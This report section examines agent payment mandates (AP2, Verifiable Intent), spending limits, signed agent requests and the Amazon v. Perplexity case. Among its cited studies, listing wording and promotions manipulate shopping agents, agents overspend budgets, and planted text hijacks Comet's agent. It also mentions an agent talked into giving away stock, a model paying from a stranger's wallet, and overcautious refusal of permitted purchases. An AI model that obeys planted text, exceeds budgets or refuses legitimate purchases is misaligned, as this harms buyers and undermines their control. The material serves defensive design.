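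When the agent finds a suitable pair, the merchant signs an order as before. This time the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them along with the open ones. The merchant and the credential provider check that the buyer's open mandate names this agent's key and that the closed mandate meets every term they received. The agent shows each of them only the terms it needs. For example, if the buyer had approved five shops, the shop making the sale need not learn about the other four.

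AP2 recommends giving a mandate the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. The open mandates in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* last one hour. That is long enough for an errand, but the documentation also describes an agent that waits for a pair of shoes to fall below $100, which could take weeks.

An agent might also try to use one permission twice. AP2 forbids it to present a second open mandate until it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt. This rule relies on the agent to comply, though AP2 otherwise treats the agent as a possible attacker, so much of the protection depends on the companies that check mandates. Two shops that never communicate cannot notice the repetition, but a credential provider that receives both payment requests can.

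A company that receives a term it does not recognise must treat that term as unmet. It can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the exact order. A merchant that is unsure what the buyer wants can do the same.

### The headphones request, written as a mandate

Suppose the buyer asks for wireless headphones under $150 that are good for running, from either of two shops, today. In AP2's terms, the open mandates would look roughly like this:

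| Request | What the buyer signs | Who checks it | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless headphones | A list of acceptable product numbers, quantity 1 | Merchant | Yes for the product number, no for whether the list is right |
| Under $150 | A maximum of 14,999 cents | Credential provider, network | Yes |
| From either of two shops | Allowed merchants, listed in both mandates | Merchant, credential provider, network | Yes |
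| On the usual card | Allowed payment method: card ending 4242 | Credential provider, network | Yes |
| Today | Expiry at midnight | Everyone who receives a mandate | Yes |
| By this agent only | The agent's public key | Everyone who receives a mandate | Yes |
| Good for running | No standard field | Nobody | No, this needs judgement |

AP2 has no standard field for the "wireless headphones" in the first row. It matches products by an identifier, often the shop's stock number, so someone, usually the agent, has to list acceptable products before the buyer signs. Most of the judgement about which headphones are good for running therefore goes into making that list. The buyer can review it, but a buyer who needs the agent's help probably doesn't know which stock numbers are good for running.

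If the buyer leaves out the product list and signs only a price and two shops, the agent could buy a $149 toaster from either shop and pass every check.

A company can also define new kinds of terms if it publishes a method for evaluating them. For headphones, "good for running" might become a weight below 30 grams and a certain water-resistance rating. Software can check these terms if the shop recognises them and publishes the headphones' weight and rating. Someone still has to judge whether light, water-resistant headphones are what this runner needs.

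Whether an agent can keep to even a simple price limit depends on what the merchant discloses. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which proposes a test of how ready merchants are for agents, opens with an agent that must book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The agent reads everything on the rate page for those dates but cannot tell whether the stay is within budget.

AP2 applies the ceiling to the final charge, $141 in this case. Tax and delivery therefore count toward "under $150", which may not be what the buyer meant, since a $145 pair that came to $158 with tax and delivery would be over the limit. The specification is also inconsistent about the ceiling's unit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the ceiling as a whole number of cents, and one of its examples writes $200 as 20000. Another example writes a ceiling as 100.50, which fits only if the unit is dollars. Two companies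 that read the field differently would disagree by a factor of 100.

The buyer's $150 ceiling is in the payment mandate, so the shop need not see it unless it processes its own payments. If the credential provider or the network shares the payment mandate with the issuer, which AP2 allows but does not require, the issuer sees more than it does today and could confirm that the buyer had permitted this shop and a charge of $141. It still would not know what was bought, because the order cannot be recovered from its hash.

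### What changed from the 2025 version

AP2's first version, 0.1, had three mandates. An intent mandate recorded the buyer's request in free text, a cart mandate recorded the merchant's offer, and a payment mandate authorised the charge. Version 0.2 has the two mandates described above, each with an open and a closed form. Research papers from late 2026 often still use the older names.

According to Aviv and colleagues, version 0.1 focused mainly on purchases made with the buyer present. Version 0.2 added a procedure for purchases made while the buyer is absent and defences against reusing a mandate.

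Defined terms can be harder for buyers to understand than free text. A buyer can tell at once whether "light headphones, good for running" is what they want, but no shop's software can verify it. Software can verify a list of stock numbers, which means very little to most buyers.

### Verifiable Intent

Verifiable Intent has no 2025 version. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) is a draft, numbered 0.1, of a chain of up to three signed layers:

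| Layer | Who signs | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | Details that identify the buyer, the card's last four digits, the public key of the buyer's device | About a year |
| 2 | Buyer's device | Buyer present: the final order and payment. Buyer absent: the limits and the agent's public key | About 15 minutes if present, 24 hours to 30 days if absent |
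| 3 (buyer absent only) | Agent | One part with the final payment, for the network, and one with the final order, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

Each layer that delegates authority includes the key that must sign the next layer. A merchant that trusts the credential provider can therefore confirm that the buyer's device signed the limits and that the agent named in those limits signed the order. The network and the merchant receive different parts of the final layer, linked by a shared hash, so the network does not need to see the shopping list and the merchant does not need to see the payment details.

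Mastercard separates terms that software enforces, such as amount, payee and merchant, from those that only describe the purchase, such as product name, brand, colour and size. A buyer could therefore sign for black headphones and receive white ones even though the signatures were valid and the enforced limits were met.

Mastercard described the system more broadly when introducing it. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, asked in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* how people can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more", and offered Verifiable Intent as the basis for an answer. The specification can usefully show that the agent stayed within certain limits, but those limits don't cover everything a buyer usually asks for, such as the colour.

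Mandates for absent buyers also last long enough for circumstances to change before the agent makes a purchase. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, Verifiable Intent's terms cover what an agent may buy and how it may pay, but not the circumstances at the time of purchase. If a buyer gives an agent a 30-day mandate to buy headphones and receives a pair as a present in the second week, the agent still has permission to buy another.

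Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes AP2 and Verifiable Intent as complementary, with AP2 defining how a buyer's consent is created and shared and Verifiable Intent supplying the proof. Both companies have contributed their specifications to the alliance, an industry body for login standards. The two overlap more than he suggests, because AP2's mandates are already signed proof and Verifiable Intent's layers contain their own checkout and payment mandates. The clearest difference is that the buyer's device always signs in Verifiable Intent, while AP2 also lets the agent provider sign on the buyer's behalf.

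### Valid permission and good choice

A valid mandate is good evidence that whoever controlled the signing key agreed to the stated terms. It also shows that the order matches what the merchant offered, that the payment belongs to that order, and that the agent stayed within the limits that software checked. If the trusted surface displayed the terms accurately and the right person was holding the phone, the buyer agreed to them.

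A fingerprint scan shows that a buyer agreed to the terms, but not that they understood them, because the scan is the same whether they studied the list of stock numbers or glanced at it.

A valid mandate also does not show that the agent chose well. The agent drafts the terms that the buyer signs, so errors or manipulation can enter before anything is signed. An agent could pass over a good pair at $90 and list two mediocre pairs at $140, and every later check would still succeed. Aviv and colleagues concluded that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the buyer's intent when someone has manipulated the agent's information.

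Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found that the wording of product listings could lead AP2 agents to make validly signed purchases that departed from the buyer's request. This happened in more than half of their trials on the models that AP2's sample agents use by default, but only about 1% of the time with one model from another developer, so training seems to help a good deal. However, a buyer has no practical way to verify that an agent can resist such wording.

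Louck and colleagues propose tying more of the purchase to the signed request. Software outside the model would compare every line of the cart with the listing the agent saw, and would let the agent look up payment details only for the buyer it is serving. In their tests, these two checks blocked the failures they were designed for without stopping any legitimate purchase. The checks cannot help when the agent picks a more expensive item that was on the page, because the cart then matches the listing. In that case, the software flags spending the buyer did not authorise and asks for confirmation. If the buyer states a budget in advance, the software avoids asking unnecessary questions.

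This would make mandates considerably stronger, but the agent could still make a poor choice within the budget. *CAVEAT* (2026) gives some idea of how often that might happen, although its tests involved no mandates. When a shopping platform promoted products other than the best one for the user, agents bought a promoted product in 62.8% of attempts, compared with 1.3% when the platform did not promote those products. The 62.8% includes any purchases that broke one of the user's firm requirements. A mandate might have stopped those, so the share that would have passed as valid is probably somewhat lower. One model bought promoted products in only 13.3% of attempts, but it rarely bought a good product either.

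A purchase can also be correct in every signed detail and still give the agent access it should not have. This matters mostly for agents, such as Codex, that buy computing or online services, because those purchases can increase what the agents can do. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only server. The price, order, mandate and delivery receipt are all valid, but the server comes with administrator rights and can affect systems outside it. A refund would return the $20 but might not remove the access.

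Zhu and Wang propose holding whatever the agent buys in quarantine until separate software has checked what the purchase allows the agent to do. In their design, a valid mandate and a delivery receipt count as evidence for releasing the purchase but are never sufficient.

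## How are spending limits enforced?

When a buyer tells an agent to spend no more than $100, the limit is only a sentence in the AI model's input. The model may overlook it, add up the total incorrectly, or make an exception because of something it reads on a web page. The model can't change a $100 limit set on the payment card, so the issuer will decline a $101 charge regardless of what the agent has read or concluded.

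An enforced limit is applied by a system outside the AI model. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a proposed framework for capping the resources agents use, combines enforced limits with instructions. The agent's prompts include how much of its budget remains so that it can pace itself, while separate software tracks its use and halts it at the limit. The software can halt an agent that ignores the prompts, but it acts only between the agent's actions, so it cannot interrupt an expensive request partway through.

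### Limits in the agent's instructions

Agents almost always obey a price limit that is easy to apply. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave sixteen models a series of invented purchases, each with a limit on what the agent could spend without asking. When an otherwise suitable product cost 1.2 times the limit, the models bought it 0.4% of the time. Even models that always bought below the limit stopped buying above it. But each product description included a line comparing the price with the limit, so the models had little to work out.

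Agents comply less often when they have to calculate the final charge. In *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), agents assembled baskets in a simulated shop with delivery fees and five or six coupons, some of which could not be combined. The budget was sometimes a cap and sometimes a range or an approximate target. Depending on the model and its settings, between 54% and 87% of the baskets met the budget, though a basket could also miss a range or target by costing too little.

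Agents also find it hard to keep to a budget over many small payments. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) set 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units, in which each use of an online tool cost between 5 and 50 units. They told the agents every price and, after each use, the total spent so far. GPT-4.1 mini still went over budget in about a third of the tasks, and GPT-5 nano in about an eighth, often because they kept retrying tools that had failed. Five methods that blocked unaffordable requests from outside the model necessarily stayed within budget every time.

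In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that five leading agents were similarly optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of warning the user early. More capable agents were only slightly better at judging their budgets.

Many of these models are small or out of date, and newer ones probably do better. But nobody in the budget tests by Shimizu, Li or Liu was trying to make the agent overspend. A model can behave quite differently when someone tries to manipulate it, as when journalists talked a shop agent into giving away its stock.

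Rules that need judgement are harder still. Shimizu and colleagues also gave the models written rules based on individual people's choices, such as "confirm first when the item is non-returnable". Without the rules, the models bought in 39% to 87% of the cases where the person would not have let them buy without approval. With the rules, they did so in 11% to 48%. The rules also made the models too cautious, raising the share of permitted purchases they failed to make from 15% to 36%.

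### Five places to apply a limit

| Place | Amount | Merchant or category | Time | Number of payments | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment token | Maximum charge | One merchant, one order | Expiry time | One | The company that issued it |
| Issuer's controls | Per purchase, per day | Location, merchant category | Daily totals | Fraud checks may stop rapid repeats | The issuer |
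| Virtual card | Per purchase, per period | Merchant category | Daily, monthly or other totals | One, if it is a one-time card | The firm that created it |
| Company approval system | Any | Anything in the company's records | Any | Any | The company |
| Smart-contract wallet | Per payment, per period | Approved addresses | Time windows, running totals | Caps on frequency | The wallet's owner |

The payment token is the narrowest of these. OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol for ChatGPT's earlier checkout, and an example in the protocol's *Delegate payment* allows one charge of at most $100, at one merchant, for one checkout session, before a set time. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI sets the maximum and the expiry from what the user has chosen to buy. If the agent has put the wrong $95 item in the basket and the user doesn't notice, the limit will be set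 to cover that item and won't stop the purchase.

Card issuers' controls apply whether a person or an agent is using the card. Stripe lets businesses create their own cards, and its *Issuing authorization rules* describes how a business can block purchases based on location, amount or signs of fraud. The system can then text the cardholder, who confirms the purchase and tries again. When an agent is buying, this check helps only if the text reaches a person, because an agent that can read the buyer's messages might be able to confirm its own purchase.

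A virtual card is a card number with no physical card, and a firm can create one for a single agent. One example in Stripe's *Issuing for agents* restricts a card to airlines and hotels, and another sets limits of $100 per purchase and $1,000 per month. Categories describe the seller, not the goods, so a card restricted to hotels can pay for a hotel's spa as well as a room. If the firm sets no limit, Stripe applies one of $500 a day. Spending on an old card counts toward its replacement's limits, so an agent cannot get a new allowance by having its card replaced.

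Mastercard would rather agents use payment tokens than one-time virtual card numbers. Its chief executive, Michael Miebach, told analysts that the company does not support one-time numbers as a solution, and called them a bridge that some payment processors have chosen. The Paypers reports that with Mastercard's token system, Agent Pay, both the merchant and the issuer know that an agent is paying. This is an advantage, because a one-time card can look like any other card to the merchant. Mastercard also has a commercial reason to prefer tokens, since it sees room to charge for new uses of them.

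A company can also run its own approval software. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe can send the company each purchase request, and the company's software has two seconds to approve or decline it. That is too short for a person to review the purchase, but the software can check records the issuer doesn't have, such as whether another agent ordered the same item yesterday. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a working system that controls what a company's staff spend on AI models. It tracks each person's spending by day, week and month, and can block one costly family of models while leaving cheaper ones available.

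Crypto wallets have no issuer to enforce limits, but a wallet can be a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that checks each payment before making it. *AESP* (2026), a proposed design, puts every payment through eight checks, including its amount, the time, and the agent's totals for the past day, week and month. These totals include payments that the wallet has approved but not yet completed. Any payment the rules do not permit goes to a person for review. If an agent has several sets of rules, the most permissive one that matches the payment applies. For example, if a buyer sets a $20 limit for routine payments but forgets to delete a $1,000 emergency rule, the effective limit is $1,000.

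### Thirty purchases of $95

Suppose a small firm gives an agent a virtual card for office supplies with a limit of $100 per purchase. The agent orders a $95 box of printer cartridges, loses track of the order and places it again, repeating the mistake until it has bought thirty boxes in a month. Each purchase is under the limit, so they all go through, and the firm spends $2,850.

Now suppose the card also has a monthly ceiling of $500. The issuer approves a purchase of *a* dollars only if both of these hold, where *S* is what the agent has already spent that month:

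a ≤ 100

S + a ≤ 500

After five boxes, *S* is $475. A sixth would bring the total to $570, so the issuer declines it.

Zhang and colleagues identified this weakness in their survey of blockchain payments between agents. They found that checks on individual payments miss the pattern across them, so a series of valid payments can go beyond what the buyer intended. They mention splitting and timing as well as repetition, which happened with the cartridges. An agent could split a $285 order into three payments of $95 to get under the limit. If the ceiling resets on the first of the month, the agent could also buy five boxes on 31 March and five more on 1 April, spending $950 in two days. Applying the ceiling to a total over the past 30 days, like the ones in *AESP*, would prevent this.

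Some wallets limit an agent's cumulative spending, and cards can too if somebody sets the limit. Zhang and colleagues include such wallets in their own classification, so they overstate the problem somewhat when they write that spending rules do not capture cumulative spending. More ambitiously, their survey proposes that systems should also look at how often an agent pays and whom it pays, and tighten its permissions when its behaviour changes.

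An agent can exceed even a cumulative limit if the running total is out of date. Stripe warns that its totals can lag by up to 30 seconds, so an agent that placed ten $95 orders within a few seconds might get more than five approved.

Limits on individual agents can also leave a gap when several agents share a job. A firm's four agents, each with a $500 limit, can together buy $1,900 worth of cartridges without any of them reaching its limit. *Concordat* (2026), software for building agents, avoids this by splitting a single budget. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent's allowance comes out of the first's, so they cannot both spend the same money.

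Spending limits can fail because of bugs in the code that enforces them. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat*, an early release, accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 that handed another agent minus $50 ended up with $150. It also failed to stop agents that had used up their dollar budgets. The next version fixed both bugs.

### Mandates that a stablecoin payment only partly enforces

A buyer can put limits in a mandate, but they work only if a system checks them before the money moves. With a card, the issuer of a restricted token can check them. With a stablecoin, the only check is in the stablecoin's contract on the blockchain, and that contract checks only what the buyer's wallet has signed. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authority gap" for the difference between the mandate's terms and the terms that the signature enforces.

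A mandate might allow one $5 payment for a particular data file and require a named facilitator (a company that submits signed payments to the blockchain) to submit it. In a standard x402 payment, the wallet's signature covers the payer, the seller's address, the amount, a period of validity and a random number that prevents reuse, but not the file or the facilitator. Anyone who obtains the signature can therefore submit the payment, and a seller who checks only the amount and the recipient could count it toward a different $5 order.

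The researchers listed nine ways to violate a mandate, such as paying the wrong recipient, taking too much or paying after the deadline. They tested these against 12 ways of authorising a payment, using local copies of deployed contracts so that no real money moved. The results of all 31,800 trials matched what they had predicted from the contracts' rules. The 300 trials of each combination always had the same outcome, so the researchers suggest counting these as 106 separate checks.

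Standard x402 payments prevented seven of the nine violations but never prevented submission by the wrong party or use for the wrong order. Giving someone an unlimited allowance to draw on the wallet permitted six violations, including payments to the wrong recipient and withdrawals 30 days after the deadline. With every method tested, the payer could revoke a payment only if the revocation reached the blockchain before the payment did.

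To see how common the gap is, the researchers sampled 26,653 payments made between May and November 2026 in the stablecoin USDC on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. For 98.7% of them, anyone who held the signature could have submitted the payment. The signature fixes the amount and the recipient, so someone with a copy could not steal the money. They could delay the payment, or submit it before the facilitator does, so that the seller thinks it has failed. You and colleagues observed no case of this and describe their finding as "exposure, not harm". The median payment was about half a cent.

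Their repair, called Mandatelock, is a small contract that receives the payment and forwards it to the seller. The wallet signs a fingerprint of the full mandate, and the contract releases the money only if the order, the facilitator, the time and the other terms match it. Mandatelock rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests. It uses 25% more gas (the unit in which a blockchain measures fees) than a transfer that only the recipient can submit, which added $0.00018 per payment.

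The repair has drawbacks. The wallet's approval screen shows the contract's address instead of the seller's, which makes it harder for a person to check who will get the money. The buyer also has to trust the software that turns the mandate into the signed message. Mandatelock handles only single payments of an exact amount, so it would enforce the price of one box of cartridges but not the $500 monthly ceiling.

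### What tight limits cost

Spending limits sometimes block useful purchases as well as bad ones. If the firm's printer breaks after the agent has spent $475, the card will decline a $95 replacement part just as it declined the sixth box of cartridges. The firm can raise the limit once someone notices the problem, but a higher limit also allows more waste in every later month. One solution is a temporary rule, provided someone makes sure it expires.

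There is little good evidence on how many useful purchases limits block. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that paid for data with limits of $10 per request and $100 per day. The limits cut total spending from $550 to $400, and the share of successful requests fell from 66.7% to 52.8%. However, the simulation included deliberate overspending and forged proofs of payment, so many of the blocked requests were supposed to be blocked. The fall in successful requests is therefore weak evidence of how often limits interfere with ordinary work.

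The tasks with paid tools are more informative, because Liu and colleagues worked out which ones an agent could solve within the budget. With GPT-4.1 mini, a simple method that cut off any line of work that would exceed the budget solved only 55% of those tasks. Their own method, which predicted the cost of the agent's whole plan before each payment and showed the agent why a plan was too expensive, solved 78%. Both methods always kept spending within the budget, so the difference came from how well the agent could plan around it. A buyer who sets a limit on the card should therefore also tell the agent about it, because an agent that learns of the limit only when the card declines a payment may already have wasted most of the money.

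This is also why a test of safety alone can mislead. A proposal on Manifund, a site where researchers seek funding, notes that an agent that refuses every purchase will avoid the bad ones but also fail to make the legitimate ones. It would pair each trap with a similar purchase the agent ought to make, and compare controls on both. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) similarly argues that the aim should be to widen the range of actions people can safely delegate.

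### What limits cannot catch

An amount limit caps how much a buyer can lose on a bad purchase, but it does not help the agent choose well. Shimizu and colleagues found that agents were not much more careful as the price approached the limit. Under instructions that left them reasonably free, they bought between 91% and 99% of the time whether the price was 12% or 90% of the limit. They also bought 89% of the time after reading that the item was a poor match for the buyer's taste.

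Some bad purchases are too small for an amount limit to stop. The Manifund proposal would test for failures such as a $1 trial that turns into a subscription, an unnecessary payment for online data, and a stablecoin payment sent before anyone has checked the delivery, but it has no results yet. A single-use token should stop the subscription, because the seller cannot charge it again. A reusable card with a $100 limit would allow a $30 monthly fee until somebody noticed it on the bill.

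Mastercard describes the main challenge as turning what the buyer wants into "enforceable constraints before money moves". Taste is hard to express as such a constraint, whether in a spending limit or a mandate, which is one reason to have a person approve purchases above a certain amount or of an unusual kind.

Spending limits also apply to each buyer separately, so they don't cap the total a scammer can take from many buyers. Someone who plants a misleading product page can take $95 from each of a thousand buyers with $100 payment limits, for a total of $95,000, and no single card will show anything unusual. Only a party that sees many buyers' payments, such as a card network or an agent provider, has much chance of spotting the fraud.

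A spending limit applies only to the account it is set on. When an OpenAI research model paid a fee from a stranger's wallet, no limit on the model's own account could have stopped it.

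## How do shops and banks recognise an authorised agent?

A mandate and a spending limit are little use to a buyer if the shop blocks their agent. Online retailers have spent years building defences against bots that test stolen card numbers, copy prices and buy up scarce goods before people can. A shopping agent looks much like these bots to the shop, because it also loads pages quickly and goes to the checkout. If the shop makes an exception for shopping agents, a criminal can disguise a bot as one.

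Shops have long sorted automated visitors by the user-agent string, a line of text that names the visiting software, and the network address the software connects from. Bots can fake both, according to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, written for Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites.

### A signature on each request

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 so that shops could recognise agents Visa has approved. It developed the protocol with Cloudflare, based on a Cloudflare proposal for signing the web requests that bots send. Mastercard's Agent Pay is also based on that proposal, and American Express plans to use it too.

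The agent's developer first registers with Visa, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. When the agent requests a page from a shop's website, it signs the request with its private key. In Cloudflare's example, the signature covers the shop's web address and the particular page. It comes with the key's identifier, a start time, an expiry time one hour later, a single-use random number and a tag indicating whether the agent is browsing or paying.

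The shop can check the signature itself or leave the job to a company like Cloudflare, which runs seven checks:

1. Confirm that the request includes a signature and the details needed to check it.
2. Read the key's identifier and, unless a copy is already stored, fetch the public key from the directory.
3. Confirm that the current time falls between the start and the expiry.
4. Reject the request if its random number has appeared recently.
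5. Confirm that the tag is one of the two permitted, for browsing or for paying.
6. Rebuild, from the request as it arrived, the text that the agent should have signed.
7. Use the public key to verify the signature against that text.

A thief who copies a signed request therefore cannot use it at another shop, because the rebuilt text would contain a different address. The thief also cannot send it again to the same shop, because the random number would repeat. But if a thief stole the private key, their requests would pass all seven checks until Visa removed the public key from its directory and stored copies expired. The signature in the example also does not cover the contents of the basket; a mandate covers those.

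A shop can still refuse an agent that passes the checks. Cloudflare planned a setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard through a shop's bot defences, but the shop would have to turn it on.

### What travels with the agent

Visa says an approved agent can tell a shop whether it is seeking product details or making a purchase, whether its buyer already has an account or has visited before, and, optionally, how it will pay.

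The card network identifies the buyer in a signed statement called an identity token. Visa's version can also include a device identifier, a location and loyalty numbers. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, describes how a shop should check the token. The shop confirms that the identity data has the same random number and key as the signed request, so that nobody can attach one buyer's identity to another agent's visit. It then checks that the network issued the token, that the token has not expired and, if it names a shop, that it names this one. After that, the shop can look up the customer and apply the usual discounts.

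An agent's visit looks anonymous without a token, so a regular customer who sends an agent may lose member prices. A token identifies the customer to the shop, sometimes while the agent is only comparing prices. Mastercard lists tracking across merchants as a risk and tells shops to use the identifiers only for their intended purpose, but this protection depends largely on shops following the instruction.

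The bank that issued the card never sees the web request, so it relies on the payment token, which can mark a purchase as an agent's. Mastercard's guide does not allow agents to pay with a card the buyer has saved at a shop, even if they have logged in to the buyer's account, because the bank would see an ordinary purchase and could not apply the checks it reserves for agents. An agent that works outside the network's rules can still log in as the customer and pay with the saved card, and neither the shop nor the bank then has a reliable sign that software placed the order.

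American Express is better placed to connect the two because it is both the network and the issuer. Under the system it launched in April 2026, cardholders use the Amex app to link their cards to particular agents and to see every link and pending purchase.

### The company or the person behind the agent

Visa's signature identifies an agent, and the identity token identifies a cardholder. Neither is much help to a supplier checking whether an order from a company's purchasing agent really came from that company.

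The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system of 20-character codes that identify companies and other organisations in financial transactions. A digital version of the code lets an organisation prove its identity with a signature. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes adding "Agent Mandate Credentials", which would let an agent prove which organisation it acts for and what authority that organisation has given it. A supplier could then check an agent it had never dealt with, whether or not a card was involved.

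GLEIF thinks existing law can already settle who is responsible for an agent, but that there is no practical way yet to show who gave it authority. It also acknowledges that its own approach would be too slow if an outside body had to vouch for each new agent, because companies will probably use agents in groups, many of which exist only for one small task, and will need to issue and cancel their credentials constantly. The company would have to issue the credentials itself, while keeping a link that outsiders can trace back to its verified identity. The working paper only offers concepts for pilots, in supplier payments and in buying data, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works. GLEIF also has an interest in wider use of its identifiers.

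Some sellers care less about who the buyer is than about whether each order comes from a different person. For example, a ticket seller may allow four seats per person, but a tout with ten cards could send ten agents, each with a valid signature and a genuine card. Proof of personhood would show that one distinct, verified person is behind an agent, ideally without revealing who. But someone has to verify that person first, with an official document or a body scan, and anyone who can't or won't be verified loses access.

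| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What a seller can learn | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | Card network | A registered agent sent this request | Whether the agent chose well |
| Identity token | Card network | Which cardholder the agent serves | Whether the cardholder wants this item |
| GLEIF's proposed credential | The organisation, through GLEIF's system | Which organisation gave the agent authority, and for what | Whether the agent used that authority sensibly |
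| Proof of personhood | Whoever verified the person | One distinct human is behind the agent | Who that is and whether they can pay |

### A genuine agent can still do harm

A valid signature on a web request, like a valid mandate, is no evidence that the agent chose well. Mastercard tells merchants that the card networks have vetted a certified agent and that the agent follows their rules, but that certification does not replace a shop's own fraud controls.

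Manipulation is harder to spot, because the attacker doesn't need to impersonate anyone. In August 2025 the browser maker Brave disclosed a weakness in Comet, a rival browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI company Perplexity. According to Search Engine Journal, attackers could use planted text to reach data in the user's other open tabs. If Comet's agent had signed its requests, the signatures would have stayed valid during such an attack, because the genuine agent would still have been sending them.

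Shops can use identification to reduce this risk a little. Mastercard advises them to remove advertisements from the pages they serve to verified agents, because an agent may mistake an advertiser's text for an instruction. But a dishonest shop that recognises an agent can show it a higher price or a misleading description that the buyer would never see when visiting the page in person.

A missing signature is also weak evidence of bad intent. Mastercard expects that agents people run for themselves, such as the open-source OpenClaw, will not have network credentials, so a shop that checks only for a signature cannot tell them from a criminal's bot.

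It is unclear how often shops turn away legitimate agents. Visa named mistaken blocking as one of the problems its protocol should solve but gave no rate, and Cloudflare's account of the protocol gives no figures for mistaken refusals or for losses to bots. Both companies benefit if shops adopt it. Visa's announcement cited data from the software company Adobe showing that AI-driven traffic to US retail sites rose more than 4,700% in a year. That growth was probably from a low base, and the figure does not show how many of the visitors were agents trying to buy or how many the shops blocked.

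### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shop may also recognise an agent and still refuse it. The main legal test of a shop's right to do this is Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders.

The two companies had already clashed. In a letter on 31 October 2025 demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) said that Perplexity had earlier run agents through Amazon accounts it managed itself, which made it hard for customers to return goods. Amazon said that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms, then broke this agreement with Comet. Perplexity also declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

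Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damage.

On 9 March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case proceeds. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, an agent needs consent from both the customer and the shop. The order required Perplexity to keep its agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and to destroy the data they had collected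 there. It never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it the following week.

Stockopedia reports that at the appeal hearing Judge Eric Tung suggested a comparison in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker noted that the law dates from 1986 and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

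The court ruled for Perplexity on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning, which depended on how Comet works. The agent sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser, on the user's machine, exchanges data with Amazon, so Perplexity's servers did not access Amazon's computers. Perplexity also did not access them by using the agent as a tool, because the law concerns access by a person, and the person here was the user. The court added that the law carries criminal penalties, so judges should resolve doubts against liability. A ruling for Amazon could have exposed ordinary Comet users to prosecution for helping Perplexity access Amazon's computers.

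An earlier Ninth Circuit ruling had seemed to favour Amazon. It held a company called Power Ventures liable under the same law for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. But the judges in that case focused on authorisation and more or less assumed that the company itself had gained access.

The August ruling protects a particular design, and the court stressed that it was not creating general rules for AI agents. An agent that does the same errand for the same buyer could still break the law if it runs on its provider's servers and connects to Amazon from there. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents use. The legal distinction is an odd one for shopping, because where the browser runs has little to do with whether the buyer consented or the agent is safe.

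On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

Perplexity asked Judge Chesney's court to dismiss the new complaint. On 1 December the judge removed parts of it but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The device could matter a great deal if the assistant reaches Amazon by a different route on a phone, because the August ruling strongly emphasised the route. As of early December 2026, no injunction keeps Comet out of Amazon, and no court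 has made a final decision in the dispute.

### Whether a shop may refuse the buyer's agent

The Ninth Circuit left shops free to restrict access through their terms of service. Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn, won in the same court under the hacking law in 2022 but then lost the contract claim because it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

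Contract law may be an awkward way to act against an agent provider. In a popup that it began showing to users of Meta's agent Muse on 20 September, Amazon calls the agent's access a violation of conditions "to which our customers have agreed". That agreement binds the customers, and Amazon could enforce it by suspending their accounts, but this would punish people it wants to keep. To reach Perplexity or Meta, Amazon would have to show that the company itself accepted the conditions or wrongly interfered with the customers' agreement. A claim about what Perplexity's own employees did on Amazon's site might avoid this problem, and at a hearing in November the judge indicated that one such claim could be viable.

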